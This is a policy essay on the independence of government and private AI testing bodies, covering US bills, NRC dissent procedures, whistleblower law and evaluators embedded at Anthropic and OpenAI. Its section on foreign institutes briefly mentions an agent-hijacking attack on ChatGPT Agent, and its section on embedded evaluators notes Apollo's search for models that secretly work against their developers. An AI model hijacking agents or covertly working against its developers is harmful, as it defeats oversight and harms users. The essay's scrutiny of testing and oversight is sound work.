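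According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. Congress could require a minimum number of board members for an agency to act, as it does for the NTSB, or a majority large enough to need a vote from the minority party. Either rule could backfire in a testing body. In January 2025 the National Labor Relations Board lost the quorum it needed to decide cases after Trump fired board member Gwynne Wilcox. If a testing board needed a quorum to publish, a president could block publication by firing members. A publication deadline would be safer because it would still apply when seats were empty.

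### The American bills

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), the bill that has advanced furthest, would make CAISSI permanent without making it independent. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June 2026 with three other Republicans and a Democrat. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version prepared for that vote, would keep the unit in NIST. The Commerce Secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. Under a clause headed "optional publication", the director "may" publish an evaluation. Explicitly giving the director this choice is a small improvement on paper, but a director who used it against the Secretary's wishes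 could be dismissed immediately.

The unit's director could send assessments to the National Security Council and the White House science office without going through the Secretary. The director would have no such route to Congress, which would get an annual report from the Secretary. Publications would follow NIST's internal review procedures, which could help protect their scientific quality. Any information a company provides would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the unit could not publish it without the company's consent. That clause should not cover the testers' own scores.

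The bill would authorise $20m a year, twice the present budget, though Congress would still have to approve the money each year. This section of the bill would expire after five years. Obernolte himself considers the sum too small. Roll Call reported that he proposed raising it to $100m a year and removing the bill's limit of 15 specially hired experts, then withdrew both amendments.

Transformer argues that writing the unit into law would help to insulate it from political influence. A president could no longer abolish it with a memo, but its findings would be much less protected, because the Commerce Secretary would keep most of the powers that could be used to withhold them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who reportedly co-manages CAISSI, has supported putting it into law, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. In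 July he also told Congress that it could use more resources, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported. He has less reason to support limits on his own influence over it. A Senate bill introduced in February would also write the unit into law and has supporters from both parties, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

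The draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte wrote with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would go further. It would authorise $100m a year for three years, FedScoop reported, and move the unit out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. The unit's reports would no longer pass through NIST, but they would still go to the Commerce Secretary. Transformer's account of the draft mentions neither protection for the director nor a duty to publish. The unit would also license and oversee private auditors, and the leading developers would have to hire one, though they would not have to follow its advice. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws for three years (Nextgov, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Most Democrats objected to that, and Obernolte and Trahan turned to separate, smaller bills.

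Some members of the Science Committee have discussed moving the unit to the Department of Energy, War or State, because Commerce's main purpose is economic growth. The substitute text would only allow, but not require, the Secretary to study a transfer within the Commerce Department. Energy has secure laboratories and experts on nuclear weapons, but it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. It inherited the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power, so it too has had a stake in a technology's success. In any department, the secretary could still suppress the unit's findings.

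By early December 2026 Congress had several more ambitious proposals:

| Proposal | Who would test or investigate | Power over developers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISSI, in NIST | None; voluntary agreements | Committee approved it in June |
| Great American AI Act | CAISSI, in Commerce but outside NIST, and licensed auditors | Leading developers must have an auditor | Draft; authors pursuing separate bills |
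| FRONTIER Act | New regulator in Commerce | Could block dangerous models | Introduced in July; under revision |
| SAFE AI Act | New regulator in Commerce | Could block dangerous models | Draft |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in Commerce | Approval needed before release | Introduced in the Senate |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency (NSA) | Review required before release | Introduced on 10 November |
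| ROOT CAUSE Act | New investigations board in the cybersecurity agency CISA | None | Introduced in November |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR proposals as similar in structure. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can stop dangerous ones. After *Slaughter*, the president could probably fire the heads of these regulators at will, whatever the bills said. The proposals would also give more power to Commerce, which promotes American industry. However, they would end the testers' dependence on developers' goodwill, which moving the testers to another department could not do.

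The investigations board is closer to the NTSB, but like the NTSB in 1967, it would sit inside a larger agency. It would investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks that involve AI, and recommend ways to prevent them. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that the board's members would vote on which incidents to investigate, using published criteria, and that nobody would face legal liability because of its findings. Those rules would make it harder for one official to steer the board away from an embarrassing case.

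None of these proposals had become law by early December, and any still unfinished when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That improves the prospects for a stronger bill, but Trump could veto one that took testing away from the White House, and Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. There is rivalry over territory in Congress too. The roundup relays a report that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

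### The case against independence

A testing body may lose influence as it gains independence. Officials tend to listen to people who share their aims and whom they see every day. UK AISI has a direct line to the prime minister, and CAISI had no comparable access during the Mythos episode. A fully independent CAISSI might publish excellent reports that nobody in the White House reads. It would also lose a cabinet member who could defend its budget.

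To judge whether a model gives an attacker real help, testers may also need to know what attackers can already do. Much of that information is secret and belongs to intelligence agencies, which can refuse to share it with a body they don't trust. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wrote the American AI Security Act with a Republican colleague, argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His bill would solve the problem of access to secret information by making the NSA the tester. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department and keeps most of its work secret, so the public might learn even less. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a matter of national security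 already encourages executive secrecy and draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

The democratic objection to independence is that voters can't remove an independent official. If the head of a testing body is incompetent, or exaggerates dangers to get a bigger budget, someone accountable to voters should be able to step in. The Supreme Court's majority relied on a version of this argument, and for similar reasons Kemeny's commission wanted the president to be able to dismiss the nuclear regulator.

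This argument is much stronger for a body that can ban a product than for one that only describes it. An elected minister may reasonably decide that hospitals should buy Heron, the invented model from earlier examples, despite its risks. The minister doesn't need control over the test report to make that decision, and voters can judge the decision better if they have read the report. Testing isn't fully separate from political judgement, because a phrase such as "real help to an amateur" involves deciding how much danger matters. Ministers could openly define such phrases before the tests begin and leave the testers to decide whether a model meets the definition.

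The same division would preserve some of the benefits of closeness. A director could brief the White House every week, use secret intelligence and serve at the president's pleasure, while a publication rule like the one sketched for Heron protected the report. The president could still dismiss the director over the report's findings, but only after people had read them.

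## Protected dissent and second testers

A director with a secure job and a publication deadline may still want to keep a finding quiet. Whether it comes out then depends on the staff who produced it and whether anyone outside the agency can repeat the test.

### Dissent on paper

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has an unusually formal procedure for staff who think their agency is wrong. The NRC expects employees to discuss disagreements with their supervisors first, and hopes this will settle most of them. An employee who still disagrees can go to a more senior manager or object in writing. While a document is still a draft, the employee can file a "non-concurrence". Once the agency has taken a position, an employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion (DPO), according to the NRC.

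A panel of colleagues then reviews the differing professional opinion. In 2008 someone challenged how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was closing a safety issue about debris that might clog a reactor's cooling pumps after a pipe burst. In the memo *Ad Hoc Review Panel*, Leeds (2008), the head of the NRC's reactor office, appointed three people to examine the complaint. Such a panel reports to a senior manager, who makes the decision. Here that manager seems to have been Leeds, even though his own office was responsible for much of the disputed work. By July 2009, eight months after he appointed the panel, an appeal had reached the NRC's top civil servant. The NRC (2010) made the papers public in June 2010.

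The rules at the time allowed 120 days for a decision, and longer for complex cases (NRC, 2004). The revised rules added a "rapid resolution process" (NRC, 2023), which suggests that decisions were still too slow.

It is hard to tell how well the procedure works. The NRC has published charts of how many objections staff filed each year, but these don't show how many changed a decision or what happened to the people who filed them. NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (1999) promised to protect those people from retaliation "in any form", but this doesn't show that they were protected. The NRC set up a special panel in 2001 to judge whether the process was effective, and a later NRC review collected staff complaints about it.

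In the best-known cases, the dissenters lost. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that its reactors should shut until the owner showed that they could withstand an earthquake on nearby faults. The NRC rejected his DPO the next year. NRC staff also opposed letting a reactor at Palo Verde in Arizona run for up to 62 days after one of its two emergency generators had exploded. They were overruled, though they apparently won much of the argument. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017), a critic's account of that dispute, is subtitled "18 Reasons Why You Are Right, but Wrong".

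Even a rejected objection leaves a dated record of the manager's reasons, which a committee or journalist may later obtain. Suppose a testing body's director wants to publish only the lower of the two scores for Heron, the invented model from earlier examples. A tester who objects in writing makes the director explain that choice. But the tester can't dissent from a report that never appears, because the agency has taken no position. An AI testing body could solve this by letting staff challenge a missed deadline as if it were a decision.

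The procedure also takes experts' time. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes advanced reactors, wants the NRC to hear differing views without spending disproportionate resources on them. CAISI may struggle to find three people who understand a test and did not work on it, so it would probably have to borrow reviewers from the rest of NIST.

### What inspectors and legislators can demand

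A dissenting memo is more useful if somebody outside the agency can get it. The Commerce Department's inspector general can demand the department's records, including CAISI's, and subpoena documents from companies. The inspector general reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary, who must forward the inspector general's reports of especially serious problems to Congress within seven days.

Inspectors general usually know little about AI, so they are poorly placed to judge whether "rarely succeeds" describes Heron fairly. They are much better at finding out who received a draft, when they received it, and who told the testers to stop, which are the missing facts about the June halt. But a president can remove inspectors general, as the dismissals of January 2025 showed.

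The majority on a congressional committee can subpoena documents and witnesses. From January 2027, Democrats could use this power to demand the written instruction to CAISI, if there was one, though the White House might resist in court for a long time. Senior members of the minority can at least ask the Government Accountability Office to investigate, which has its own legal right to see agencies' records.

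### What the law protects

The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most federal civil servants, which should include CAISI's testers. They may report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law.

The protection depends on whom they tell. It doesn't cover giving classified information to a newspaper, or publishing information that a statute forbids them to disclose. Another law makes it a crime for officials to reveal companies' trade secrets, so a tester who published a developer's technical details would probably have no protection. The same tester could safely go to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, an agency that investigates retaliation, and in many cases to Congress. Staff at the National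 Security Agency have separate rules, under which complaints about secret matters mostly go through inspectors general to the intelligence committees. British law is stricter in one respect, because it does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, and the Official Secrets Act has no public-interest defence.

A president also has some control over who enforces these protections. In early 2025 Trump fired the head of the Office of Special Counsel and a member of the board that hears whistleblowers' appeals.

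The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do little for government testers, because it covers current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November. It could help testers indirectly. A company engineer who knew that the government had received an unusually tame version of a dangerous model might be able to report this without losing their job.

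Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but that many of the risks AI workers fear aren't yet illegal. The AI whistleblower bill partly addresses this by also protecting people who report a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. Retaliation would still be difficult to prove. In January, for example, OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, and the company said the two were unrelated.

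### Tests by other governments

A foreign institute answers to a different government, so it may be able to publish what a domestic one can't. The British and American institutes began sharing results in 2024, when the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and sent its findings to the American one, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Later that year they jointly tested an upgraded version, running separate tests of its skill at hacking, biology and software development, and of its safeguards. They published the results about four weeks after Anthropic released the model. Because the two institutes often used different tasks, similar results would only weakly have confirmed each other, and differences would have been hard to interpret.

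Either government can hold up a joint report by refusing to agree to the text. The developer also has influence, and may be the one that tells the public. In 2025 CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's tool for carrying out tasks online. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's experts first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but later combined them with an agent-hijacking attack that worked about half the time. Testers who stopped after the first look would have rated the product too favorably, which is a strong argument for a second team.

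An international network of government institutes has also run joint tests since late 2024. The first used Meta's Llama 3.1, and the second used models from Mistral and Google in ten languages. All the models were open-weight, so the institutes didn't need the developers' permission. The institutes found that small differences in settings could change the scores. They were mainly trying to make their methods comparable, so the tests are poor evidence of whether the governments would agree about a dangerous model, or publish their findings if they did.

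### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its talks, and OpenAI said it wanted redactions, not approval over the full text.

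Anthropic's terms for the nonprofit METR, announced ten days later, are fairly generous. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, though not to customer data or the design of its models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly challenge. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a company report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

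OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Critics quoted in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the agreements fell far short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman had promised. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

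Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, according to the terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Readers would then at least know that something was missing. Transluce, by contrast, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

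The funding also differs. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, directly for its evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, although its *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

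| Tester | Source of data | Superior | Funding | Who can stop or cut a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissenting government employee | The agency's tests | The agency's managers | The agency | The managers |
| Another country's institute | A developer, or an open-weight model | Its own government | Its own government | Its government, or either partner in a joint report |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's internal systems | METR | Takes no payment from Anthropic | Anthropic can make narrow cuts |
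| METR at OpenAI | Records of one large training run | METR | Takes no payment from OpenAI | OpenAI can remove confidential details |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic's internal systems | Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic has more control than it has over METR |

METR has shown that an evaluator can criticise a company it depends on. In a May 2026 review, it agreed with Anthropic that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but called the evidence "inadequate to establish this" (METR, 2026).

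But METR has also described how dependence affects its work. After METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack, they stood by their findings but admitted that fear of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in future had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers an earlier study of several companies, says that METR offered participants a "silent exit option". If a company can withdraw unannounced, readers can't treat its absence as a warning.

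Company employees who help evaluators may also feel at risk. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information in an outside safety collaboration. Even if the dismissals were justified, other employees may now tell evaluators less.

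### Why four testers may count as two

Suppose a dangerous behaviour shows up only in a company's internal records. A tester has a 60% chance of getting the right records and, with them, a 50% chance of noticing the problem, so one tester misses it 70% of the time. Four testers with separate sources all miss it about 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

Now suppose that one company decides whether all four testers get the records. They miss the problem in the 40% of cases when nobody gets them, and in one-sixteenth of the rest, which makes about 44%. Two testers with separate sources would miss it 49% of the time and three would miss it 34% of the time, so the four do only slightly better than two with separate sources. Adding testers hardly helps, because even a hundred would miss the problem in at least 40% of cases, which is worse than three with separate sources.

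Anthropic and OpenAI can limit private evaluators' access and do without their evaluations, as the Associated Press points out. Government institutes partly share this problem, because UK AISI and CAISI also need permission to test closed models. A tester adds more independence if it tests an open-weight model or has a legal right to the records, as the EU's AI Office does.

OpenAI's four evaluators may cross-check each other even less than the example suggests, because they have different jobs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes Apollo looking for models that secretly work against their developers, METR studying OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and Transluce checking the company's own tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Dividing the work this way avoids duplication, but if METR misses something in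 that training run, the other three may never look there.

### The costs of more testers

Every additional tester is another possible source of leaks. METR (2026) describes background checks, six levels of confidentiality, and practice interviews in which staff learn to deflect sensitive questions. Only the researchers who work on an evaluation may see the model's answers. The companies have also discussed barring anyone embedded at one company from working at a rival at the same time, which seems reasonable. They have discussed having their own employees watch evaluators at work too, but this would make it harder for a worried employee to speak to an evaluator in private.

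Duplicate testing takes time from the people who could be fixing problems. If four teams each need 20 hours of help from the same engineer, the company loses two weeks of that engineer's work. The teams could share the engineer's explanations and the raw records but run their own tests and write their conclusions separately, though any gap in the records would then affect all of them.

More testers also mean more conflicting headlines. A newspaper could accurately have reported METR's review of Anthropic as either "Evaluator agrees risk is very low" or "Evaluator finds safety evidence inadequate". Testers who disagree can help by stating whether they used different model versions, tests or standards of proof.
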